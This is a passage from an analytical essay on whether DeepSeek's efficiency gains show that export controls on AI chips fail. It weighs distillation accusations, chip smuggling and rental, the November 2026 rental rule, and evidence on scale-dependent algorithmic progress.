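In the first column of results, V3 is roughly on trend at either rate. In the second, it is ahead at either rate, at most by a factor of nearly five, which is about a year and a half of progress at Lin and Heim's rate. Benchmarks don't settle which column is right, because in DeepSeek's own tests V3 scored well above Claude in mathematics (90.2 to 78.3 on one set of problems) and below it in repairing real software (42.0 to 50.8). Amodei has an interest in playing down a competitor, and he was arguing for tighter export controls. But if V3 was the weaker model, his conclusion holds even at a slower rate of progress than the one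 he chose, so "on trend or somewhat ahead" seems fair.

He also predicted that American companies would soon reach similar costs through their own work, and at least one did. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that gpt-oss, whose parameters OpenAI published in August 2025, took 2.1 million GPU-hours on H100s to train, somewhat fewer than V3 took.

### What V3 showed about the controls

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that if a developer could train a near-frontier model in 2.8 million GPU-hours on restricted chips, even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target. This prospect worried Washington. The paper also cites DeepSeek's founder, who said his company's problem was bans on chips, not money. His remark is some evidence against the idea that the company had learned to do without those chips.

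Amodei denied that the export controls had failed. He thought they were designed to deny China the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful systems to need in 2026 or 2027, not a few tens of thousands. A buyer can hide $1 billion of purchases much more easily than $100 billion. DeepSeek's H800s had probably arrived before the October 2023 ban, and Nvidia could still legally sell China the H20, a weaker chip. On this account, V3 is mostly evidence of loopholes in the first version of the rules.

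These two positions conflict less than they appear to. V3 showed that chip controls cannot hold back a capability that takes only a couple of thousand chips to train, but it had little bearing on capabilities that take a hundred times as many.

Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek was not much more short of resources than American companies, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. The technical record mostly supports him, since the largest savings have no connection with the H800's limits. But DeepSeek's engineers designed a network that could have linked 16,384 chips, and they report that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand. The controls seem to have shaped how DeepSeek moved data around and how large its cluster grew, though its choice of architecture would have made sense without them.

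### V4 and the cost of long texts

By 2026 DeepSeek had turned to inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that can handle a million tokens at once. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so it becomes impractical at such lengths. V4 alternates between two shortcuts. In some layers it merges neighbouring entries of the key-value cache and attends only to the most relevant merged entries. In others it merges larger groups of entries and attends to all the merged entries.

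DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, the larger model needs 27 percent of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 did and 10 percent of the cache, so memory that held one very long conversation could now hold ten. For the smaller model, V4-Flash, the estimates are 10 and 7 percent. These figures compare V4 with DeepSeek's own earlier model at the length that favours V4 most, and the savings shrink with shorter texts, where attention is a smaller part of the work. But agents build up long histories as they work, so the favourable case is also commercially important. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported further compression of the cache and a design that runs most layers with only 11 separate programs on the chip while writing an answer.

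V4 also helps to sort the lasting ideas from the temporary ones. It kept the mixture of experts and dropped the four-node limit.

DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model with more compute than V3, even though its methods had improved. It used 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as for V3, and more parameters for each token. Multiplying tokens by parameters used per token gives about three times V3's arithmetic. Amodei had said in 2025 that AI companies usually increase training compute even as their methods improve.

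### What distillation would change

So far the low cost of DeepSeek's models has counted as evidence that its methods are efficient. That evidence would be weaker if the company had used its rivals' models to develop its own.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is an ordinary technique. DeepSeek used answers from an early version of R1 to train V3, and it built V4 by distilling its own specialist models into one. The dispute is over distilling other companies' models. In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies used proxies to evade geographic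 restrictions, and DeepSeek used what it obtained to train both V3 and R1. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it had let DeepSeek understate its costs. China called the accusations groundless.

Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would have taken 10^25 FLOP with the old method, which suggests that h = 10. If the developer would have needed twice the compute without a stronger model's answers to learn from, its methods account for only a factor of 5. The other factor of 2 depends on the compute that someone else used to train the stronger model. The developer saves the same amount of money either way. But the factor of 2 lasts only while a stronger model exists and the developer has access to its answers, and it gives little help to anyone trying to overtake the leader.

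It is unknown how much the second factor, distillation, helped DeepSeek. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which published separate figures on campaigns against its Claude models, measured how much Chinese AI owes to distillation. The published details still give some idea of where it could have mattered.

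Initial training is the less likely place for borrowed answers to have made a difference. Even 100 billion extracted tokens would be under 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Borrowed answers should also help relatively little in predicting ordinary text. On that test, by DeepSeek's own measurements, V3's base model scored 0.548 bits per byte and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.542, where lower is better. V3 came very close to Llama with about a tenth of the arithmetic per token, which suggests that most of that saving was real. V3's lead in mathematics and programming is easier to attribute to its data, whether borrowed or better chosen, because DeepSeek had also raised the share of both subjects in its training text.

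Distillation could have contributed more to the final stage of training. DeepSeek used 1.5 million examples to teach V3 to follow instructions, so a few million well-chosen exchanges with a stronger model could have replaced or improved the whole set. But very little of the $5.6 million was spent on this stage. Distillation would mainly have saved the work of finding out what good answers look like, which is part of the research that the figure already excluded.

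DeepSeek told the referees of its paper in *Nature* that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web text used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but noted that other laboratories had since got strong results from the same recipe, so DeepSeek probably had no need to copy. Those results show that the recipe works, but they don't establish whether DeepSeek copied. The denial is also narrower than the accusation, which extends to V3 and to the models of Anthropic, Google and xAI.

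Some of DeepSeek's savings do not depend on distillation. Anyone can download V3 and count the parameters it uses for each token or measure its cache, and V4's reductions at a million tokens come from its architecture, not its training text. But DeepSeek also estimates that V4 trails the best American models by only three to six months. If DeepSeek trained V4 partly on those models' outputs, that gap does not measure how far its own methods and chips would have taken it.

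## Whether constrained developers choose efficiency instead of evasion

DeepSeek's engineers found large efficiency gains while their company was short of chips, and commentators often say the shortage caused the gains. The efficiency argument requires that to be true, and it also requires that developers pursued efficiency instead of getting more chips. Economists have studied whether shortages lead people to look for efficiency gains for almost a century. Unusually direct evidence on whether developers pursue those gains instead of more chips emerged in 2026, from a leaked investor meeting and an American rule that closed one of the main routes around the controls.

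### Scarcity as a spur to invention

The British economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, the change "is itself a spur to invention", and that the inventions will tend to use less of that input. Economists call this induced innovation, and the Brookings claim that scarcity fosters innovation is a version of it.

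In a well-known objection, W. E. G. Salter argued in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs, so a dollar saved on a cheap input is worth as much as a dollar saved on an expensive one. High chip prices alone therefore don't explain why a developer would look for ways to save on chips instead of, say, data or salaries.

Daron Acemoglu worked out a more exact condition in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010). A shortage of workers encourages technologies that lower the marginal product of labour, meaning what one more worker would add, and discourages technologies that raise it. A machine that does a weaver's job reduces what the next weaver would add, so a shortage of weavers encourages firms to develop it. A faster loom that still needs a weaver makes each weaver more productive, but firms have less reason to develop it when there are fewer weavers to use it. Acemoglu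 showed that technologies of the first kind can arise under plausible conditions, but in many standard growth models technology is of the second kind, so scarcity slows its development.

The same result holds for chips. A developer with C chips gains C × V'(hC) from a small rise in the efficiency multiplier h. If it loses half of its chips, a better method improves only half as many chips, but each extra unit of effective compute is worth more. Losing chips therefore raises the gain from efficiency only if the curvature R is above 1, which is also when a better method makes the next chip worth less.

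This supports the efficiency argument up to a point, because if scarcity pushes a developer into efficiency research, that research also reduces its demand for chips. But both effects are small for a developer that wants the best model it can get. With the exponents of 0.05 and 0.15 assumed earlier for training loss, losing half its chips raises its gain from efficiency research by 3.5 and 11 percent respectively. The gain doesn't change if the developer values each doubling of effective compute equally, and it falls by half if the developer has more customers than it can serve. Scarcity strongly encourages research only when a developer has a fixed goal, because reaching that goal with half the chips takes twice the algorithmic efficiency.

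The same arithmetic explains why companies with plenty of chips also work on efficiency. A method that saves 20 percent frees 4,000 chips at a company that has 20,000, and 200,000 at a company that has a million. OpenAI, which has plenty of compute, advertises savings of about 20 percent.

Evasion also weakens the incentive to economize that Hicks described. If a developer can get a smuggled chip for $60,000, saving one chip is worth no more than $60,000 to it, however few chips the regulator allows it to buy. Leaky controls should therefore produce less efficiency research than tight ones.

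### Energy prices and rare earths

The best-known test of Hicks's idea is David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), which used American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 energy technologies, some that save energy and some that supply it in new ways. Popp found that inventors turned to these fields when energy prices rose, after accounting for the stock of earlier inventions they could build on. His long-run elasticity was about 0.35, so a doubling of energy prices raised the fields' share of all patents by roughly 27 percent. More than half of the effect came within five years. The stock of useful earlier knowledge also mattered, so high prices spur less invention in a field where ideas are running out.

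Popp's finding makes it plausible that scarce chips lead to some chip-saving research. But the effect was moderate, and he studied a price that rose for everyone, whereas export controls ration chips for one group of buyers. He also counted inventions, and a country can invent better insulation while also drilling for more oil, so the finding doesn't show that efficiency research replaces efforts to get more of the scarce resource.

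A closer parallel is China's sharp cut in 2010 to its own export quotas for rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, catalysts and electronics. Laura Alfaro, Harald Fadinger and colleagues found in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025) that innovation then surged outside China in the industries that use the most rare earths, and that those industries' exports also rose. They estimated that rare earths are hard to replace with other inputs, and in their model this is why a shortage leads firms to find ways to get more out of each kilogram. The episode is a strong precedent for the first half of the premise, that constrained developers pursue efficiency.

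China's rare earth quotas are a poor precedent for the claim that constrained developers will choose efficiency instead of evasion, because the quotas were also widely evaded. According to a 2012 Chinese government white paper, foreign customs offices in 2011 recorded more than twice as much rare earth arriving from China as Chinese customs recorded leaving. Foreign industry was inventing ways to use less rare earth while large-scale smuggling was going on.

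*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, 2024), a broader study of patents, found that as the two countries' research in a field drew apart, Chinese patenting in the field rose but the productivity and market value of Chinese firms fell. This is a correlation, and decoupling has causes besides export controls. But it suggests that inventive activity can rise despite a net loss, so a count of clever papers from Chinese laboratories can't show that the controls haven't harmed them.

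### Why DeepSeek looked for savings

DeepSeek's history suggests that scarcity was only part of the reason for its efficiency. Multi-head latent attention, the method behind most of its memory savings, began when a young researcher proposed an alternative design out of personal interest. The company then formed a team that spent months making it work. Liang gave this account in an interview that 姚 (2026) retells in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*. The idea had no obvious connection to a shortage, but scarcity may have influenced the decision to spend months developing it, since Hicks's mechanism would work through a company's priorities.

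Liang described those priorities to his investors in May 2026. He said that a large company can solve a problem by adding resources, while DeepSeek puts the efficiency of its spending first. 李 and 温 quote him as wanting models that people can afford, "especially" when China is short of compute. He also gave a motive unrelated to chips, saying that his staff are ordinary people who know what it is to pay for things and that many of them want the service to be cheaper. He thought that other start-ups had little commercial reason to pursue efficiency because lower costs lead to lower prices.

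Shortages can also pull researchers away from efficiency. In extracts printed in 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), Liang says that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data because the company could not afford as much high-quality data as its American competitors. The theory does not guarantee that a constrained company's best people will work on whatever saves the most chips.

Scarcity seems to have encouraged efficiency research at DeepSeek and strongly influenced which kinds of savings it pursued. The first half of the premise holds in this modest form.

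### The leaked meeting and its reliability

The most useful source for the second half is the same meeting with investors. A transcript spread on Chinese social media in July. 姚 describes it as a 42-page PDF that gives 20 May as the date of the recording and 16 July as the date of its own compilation. Speech-recognition software transcribed nearly four hours of audio, and an AI system tidied up the result. According to a note in the document, the transcript does not distinguish speakers and may get names and numbers wrong. 姚 searched for the original audio but found no public copy.

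The investor that 李 and 温 consulted vouched for the record, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it, as Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that the founder, Liang, was frustrated that someone had shared his candid remarks and told prospective backers to wait before joining a second round of funding. His reaction indirectly confirms the record, because he would have complained of fabrication if someone had invented the remarks.

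Liang was trying to raise money, mostly for chips, so he had a reason to stress how badly he needed them. He would have had less reason to exaggerate anything that might embarrass him with regulators.

### Liang on scaling, money and chips

His central claim was that DeepSeek sizes its models to the resources it has. He also told the investors that Silicon Valley's talk of scaling reaching its end applied only there, because Chinese companies were nowhere near that point. 李 and 温 and 界面新闻 both report that he could see no ceiling yet and would spare no effort to push further. For a developer with that outlook, V(x) still rises at every level of effective compute it can imagine reaching.

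Liang described efficiency as a way to scale further, and he wanted to keep reducing costs partly so that he could spend the savings on larger models. This is close to the opposite of what the efficiency argument requires, which is that developers use their savings to get by with fewer chips.

Liang says in the transcript that DeepSeek will buy as many chips as it can get at a reasonable price, and will accept a certain premium. Ideally, he would turn all of the new funds into chips within half a year, but he doubts that he can. He says his purchasing department will have done superbly if it spends 20 billion yuan by the end of the year. Even that would leave more than half of the money unspent, because the funding round, which closed in late May, raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing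 Resources*. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 20 billion yuan would buy around 60,000 chips.

By Zhang's account of the minutes, DeepSeek then had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. According to the transcript, more would follow in the next few months, nearly all from Nvidia. These deliveries show that DeepSeek, despite its reputation for needing few chips, was adding them quickly even before its first outside funding round closed. They aren't proof of evasion, because Washington had been willing since January to consider licences for the H200.

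While explaining why DeepSeek depends less on Huawei's chips than the large internet companies do, Liang says in the transcript that his company can buy some "noncompliant" cards. 李 and 温 don't include this remark in their extracts, so their source vouched for it only as part of the whole record. The Chinese words for "noncompliant" and "compliant" differ by a single syllable, and the transcription software may have confused them. Liang also did not say which rules the cards would break, or that DeepSeek had already bought any. Still, "noncompliant" fits the context, since access to ordinary licensed chips would not have set DeepSeek apart from the internet companies.

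If the transcript is accurate on this point, Liang, who heads the company that inspired the efficiency argument, regarded ungoverned chips as a normal source of supply. Even without the remark, the rest of the meeting is hard to reconcile with the second half of the premise, because he wanted both the research and every chip he could get.

He didn't have to choose because the two activities draw on different resources. Efficiency research mostly takes the time of a few skilled people, plus some chips for experiments. Evasion takes money, intermediaries and a tolerance for legal risk. A developer with fifty billion yuan can buy chips as fast as sellers will supply them, but cannot quickly build a larger team of good researchers. Economists would expect one activity to crowd out the other where they compete for the same budget, and here they barely do.

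Domestically made chips are one source of ungoverned compute, and efficiency research can even make them more useful. DeepSeek has developed a programming language, TileLang, that reduces its dependence on Nvidia's software, and it has been working with Huawei to run its models on Huawei's processors. According to Zhang's minutes, the loss of performance is 1 to 2 percent. In the transcript, Liang estimates that four of Huawei's newest chips match one of Nvidia's GB300s and that Huawei is about two years behind. Huawei had promised DeepSeek 16,000 chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's, and could not make enough to promise more.

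### The scale of diversion and rental

DeepSeek is one company, and perhaps an unusually ambitious one, so it may not be representative of Chinese AI developers. Available estimates suggest that the flow of restricted chips into China grew as methods improved, whereas it should have shrunk if efficiency were replacing evasion across Chinese AI.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more for 2026. At $50,000 per chip, that is about 220,000 chips, most of them presumably more powerful than those of 2024. The analysis also estimates that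 restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

None of these figures is precise. The range for 2024 covers more than an order of magnitude, and SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers, so it benefits when the subject looks important. Because the estimates rest on different methods, the growth between them is uncertain as well. But the compute needed for a given capability fell about eightfold over two years if Lin and Heim's trend held, and there is no sign that smuggling fell with it. (It might have grown faster still without the better methods, which is a possibility that totals of this kind can't exclude.)

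The $11 billion excludes chips that Malaysian companies bought and rented to Chinese customers, who used them remotely. The rules had largely not covered such rentals, and even the licensing guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop what they were already doing. Large companies rented chips this way. The New York Times reported, according to the Business Times, that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese internet company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies could even legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

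Rental on these terms was often legal, but it gave developers compute that the export controls were meant to deny them. It therefore counts as evasion in the sense used here, and it let developers avoid smuggling without relying on efficiency alone.

### The rule of November 2026

That opening narrowed abruptly when BIS filed a new rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later. Exporters now need a licence for chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American-headquartered buyers. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries.

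A sudden change like this is useful evidence because developers did not choose it and had little time to prepare. If efficiency can replace ungoverned chips, a developer that loses its rented compute should turn to more efficient methods and stay roughly on schedule. If efficiency only adds to what the chips achieve, the developer should fall behind schedule.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually brings out a major release every six months. Moonshot thinks the interval could stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If compute sets the pace and each release takes the same amount, that would mean at least half of Moonshot's compute for developing models is abroad. The forecast presumably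 includes any efficiency gains its researchers expect to make in the meantime, so Moonshot apparently doubts that those gains would fully make up for the lost compute.

This is a worst-case forecast from anonymous sources. Chinese companies may also want Washington to relent, or their own government to help. But a company trying to impress customers and investors would be unlikely to suggest that it was about to fall behind.

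The case of Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is less clear because two causes may have delayed its next leading model, GLM-5.5. Z.AI had planned to release the model in November but missed the date. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said that the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Those restrictions took effect on 19 November, so they can explain little of why a model due that month was already late, though they can explain a further delay.

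On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 instead. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. That would mean using 2.7 to 4 times fewer parameters, which isn't the same as a saving in compute, because most such models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

GLM-5.4 seems to support the efficiency argument, because Z.AI offered this smaller, more efficient model when it could not yet deliver its large one. But four days is far too short to design and train a model, so the rule did not cause the research, though years of tight supply may have. Z.AI is also still training the larger model, GLM-5.5, which is to have about three trillion parameters. That is four times the size of GLM-5.4 and roughly the size that the company says its new design can already match. If the design had removed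 the need for scale, Z.AI would have little reason to keep training the larger model.

DeepSeek also responded to its shortage by rationing. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes reports from November that the company had begun to cut off long conversations by non-paying users, and that users had noticed daily limits and a lower maximum input length. DeepSeek had designed V4 to need much less computation and memory for long texts, yet within months it could not spare the compute to offer long conversations for free. DeepSeek also told its investors that it builds all of its own clusters, so the new rule may not have caused this shortage.

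### Effects on the owners of chips

The rule's clearest early effects were on the companies that own the chips. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia processors and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Asian operators began looking for American customers to replace the Chinese ones, according to the Business Times, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November.

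A fall would be expected if Chinese tenants were leaving and their chips were becoming available to other users, but this 7 percent fall could have other causes, since investors were also selling shares in AI companies that month. Because the law had forced those tenants out, the fall can't show that they wanted fewer chips.

AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who say the restrictions reduce access to chips for now but give Beijing another reason to speed up the development of its own. If that longer-run effort succeeds, Chinese developers will have replaced one kind of ungoverned compute with another rather than with efficiency.

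### What would show substitution in 2027

The evidence so far covers less than three weeks. Observers should be able to say much more by the end of 2027 if they measure the right quantities. A decline in smuggling or rental would not be enough to show that developers chose efficiency over evasion, because tighter enforcement reduces both whether or not developers still want the chips.

If fewer restricted chips are reaching China, the premium that buyers there pay over the ordinary price can show whether enforcement or substitution is the cause. Enforcement raises the premium by making chips harder to supply, whereas substitution would lower it by reducing demand.

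| What to observe | If efficiency replaces evasion | If developers pursue both |
|---|---|---|
| Premium on smuggled chips | Falls | Rises as the rule bites |
| Interval between Moonshot's major releases | Stays near six months without new chips | Approaches a year |
| Use of routes that remain open, such as data centres in the United States | Flat | Rises |
| Response when licensed or home-made chips become available | Developers leave some unsold | Developers buy all they can |

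Tighter safeguards against distillation complicate the comparison. A developer that loses access to stronger models' answers and to rented chips at about the same time may release a weaker model late, and outsiders will struggle to tell which loss was responsible. Comparing companies should help. Moonshot is reportedly worried about overseas compute, whereas distillation safeguards had already delayed Z.AI before the rule existed. If Moonshot keeps to its timetable and Z.AI does not, chips were less of a constraint than Moonshot's insiders believed. The stage of training at which a model falls short is another clue, because too little compute should mostly limit the size of the initial training run, while losing access to stronger models' answers should do more harm in the final stage.

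Domestically made chips could also produce a false positive. If Moonshot keeps releasing models every six months because Huawei has doubled its chip output, the steady schedule will seem to result from greater efficiency unless someone counts the chips.

Looking for efficiency gains too soon could produce a false negative. DeepSeek released V2, the first of its highly economical models, 19 months after the original controls of October 2022. If research prompted by the November 2026 rule takes as long, its results will appear in mid-2028. Poor results from Chinese developers in 2027 would therefore not rule out that scarcity had already prompted research into efficiency. They would, however, show that developers cannot count on efficiency to replace lost chips within a year, and a developer that has just lost its rented compute must decide long before then whether to turn to smuggling.

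## How far efficiency gains depend on having compute

The efficiency argument's second premise is that efficiency research yields gains without much compute. This could be false for a developer short of chips. Better methods might help it little because they work best in training runs larger than it can run, or the developer might never find them because the experiments take too many chips.

### What the published rates assume

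Most estimates of how fast methods improve come from comparing past models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of scaling up and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

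A small error in k makes a large difference to this result. Using only Meta's Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4 a year, while using only its Llama 3.1 models gives a factor of 20. Allowing for statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that better methods raise b and leave k unchanged, which means that a developer with 10^21 FLOP saves the same proportion of compute as one with 10^25. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, but they had too little data to test it.

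Anson Ho, the lead author, gives his own best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*: about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He also finds such numbers suspicious. At tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few methods whose benefits grew as developers used more compute. (Other estimates cluster around three or four times a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that they agree partly by accident, because some measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running it.)

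### Rebuilding the gains one change at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which methods produced the efficiency gains. They started from a 2024 estimate by another team, led by Ho, that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Replacing the modern method of encoding each token's position multiplied the compute needed by 1.44. The factor was 1.67 for the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, and 1.87 for the method of keeping the numbers inside the network in range. Other changes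 had smaller effects.

Multiplying these factors overstates the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results gave 3.55 times. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Going from pre-Transformer designs to a modern one produced a 7.9-fold gain, against a predicted 21.7. Multiplying that gain by other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts (2), better datasets (3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6) gives a total of about 76, far below 22,000.

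### Gains that grow with scale

The explanation they propose is that some methods help more in larger training runs. To test it, they trained two designs at many sizes. One was the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, the leading design for language before 2017, which reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary. The other was the Transformer, which uses attention to look back at earlier tokens directly. The LSTMs had between 1.6 and 20.5 million parameters and the Transformers between 1.6 and 29 million. After subtracting the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, they fitted these curves:

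- LSTM: loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. At equal loss, its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM trained with C FLOP is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the gain. Over the range tested, the gain rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. A Transformer with 2017 components had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so the later refinements gave about the same benefit at every size.

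The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. An influential rule from 2020 was to put most extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of text should grow together. The two rules work about equally well at the scales the 2020 study tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute as training runs grow beyond those scales.

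Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level that notable models had reached by 2023 on the long-run trend. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to Transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352, dividing compute better adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. The 22,000-fold gain the researchers were trying to explain is 6.5 times as large as this total.

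The small-scale total of 76 includes gains from data and tokens that the 3,360 leaves out. Without them, the small-scale gain is about 16, so the contrast is even sharper than it looks. By this estimate, better methods may have achieved less over a decade at 10^16 FLOP than better hardware did.

But the small training runs in these experiments are far smaller than any a company would use for a product. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 300 times the 2023 level in the extrapolation. A company training at that scale already gets most of the Transformer's efficiency gains. Scale dependence is a much greater obstacle for a university group, or for anyone trying to build a capable model on a few chips.

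### Progress relative to what?

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If a company trained the same kind of modern mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute every year and invented nothing, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger scale. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary dense Transformer would not grow at all, staying at a factor of 2. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with the dense Transformer shows whether the company's methods are improving.

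A developer whose supply of chips has stopped growing can't repeat the part of past efficiency gains that the whole field got by running the same methods at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much this matters, using figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did historically, but only about every 13 months with compute held constant at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the slower progress came from a single change, the switch to the Transformer.

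A slower rate makes evasion more attractive to a developer with a fixed goal. In the earlier example, evasion saved a developer the time h takes to double, which would be 13 months at this rate instead of eight.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to a scale about five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments, and the estimated gain depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. If that difference were 25 percent larger or smaller, and the curves still matched the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would lie anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune Transformers at large scale but little time doing so for LSTMs, so better LSTM tuning might narrow the gap. The study covers nothing after 2023, and its experiments did not test datasets, reinforcement learning or mixtures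 of experts.

Omitting mixtures of experts probably makes the paper understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. The paper assumes that they give a constant gain of a factor of 2, but Forethought cites one study that found a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The two studies differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. DeepSeek's main saving therefore came from a method that helps more in larger training runs.

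*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reaches a similar view using a different approach. It sorts methods into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. Among the compute-dependent methods, it estimates from published results compute-equivalent gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, 7 to 11 for mixtures of experts and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token looks back at only some of the earlier ones. The compute-independent methods it examined had gains of at most 1.7 each. When the estimates are multiplied together, compute-dependent methods account for 86 to 89 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, close to the 88 percent in the Gundlach paper. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the Transformer dominates both calculations.

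The paper's experiments used models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention cut efficiency to 0.52 times the baseline in the smaller model and 0.96 times in the larger one. Three compute-independent methods together improved efficiency by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger. The paper stresses that these methods helped at both sizes. However, their combined gain roughly halved as the model roughly doubled in size, so it may be small in a model thousands of times larger, though two sizes are too few to tell.

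Data from released models give mixed evidence on whether efficiency gains depend on compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period it studied, while the methods common to all developers became only 7.5 times more efficient. That supports the view that compute drives progress at the frontier. But the paper also finds that the compute needed for some modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. That figure is a best case because it includes advantages specific to one developer or model. It still shows that a developer with little compute can benefit greatly from factors that architecture experiments don't capture, most likely training data.

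### Better data and reinforcement learning

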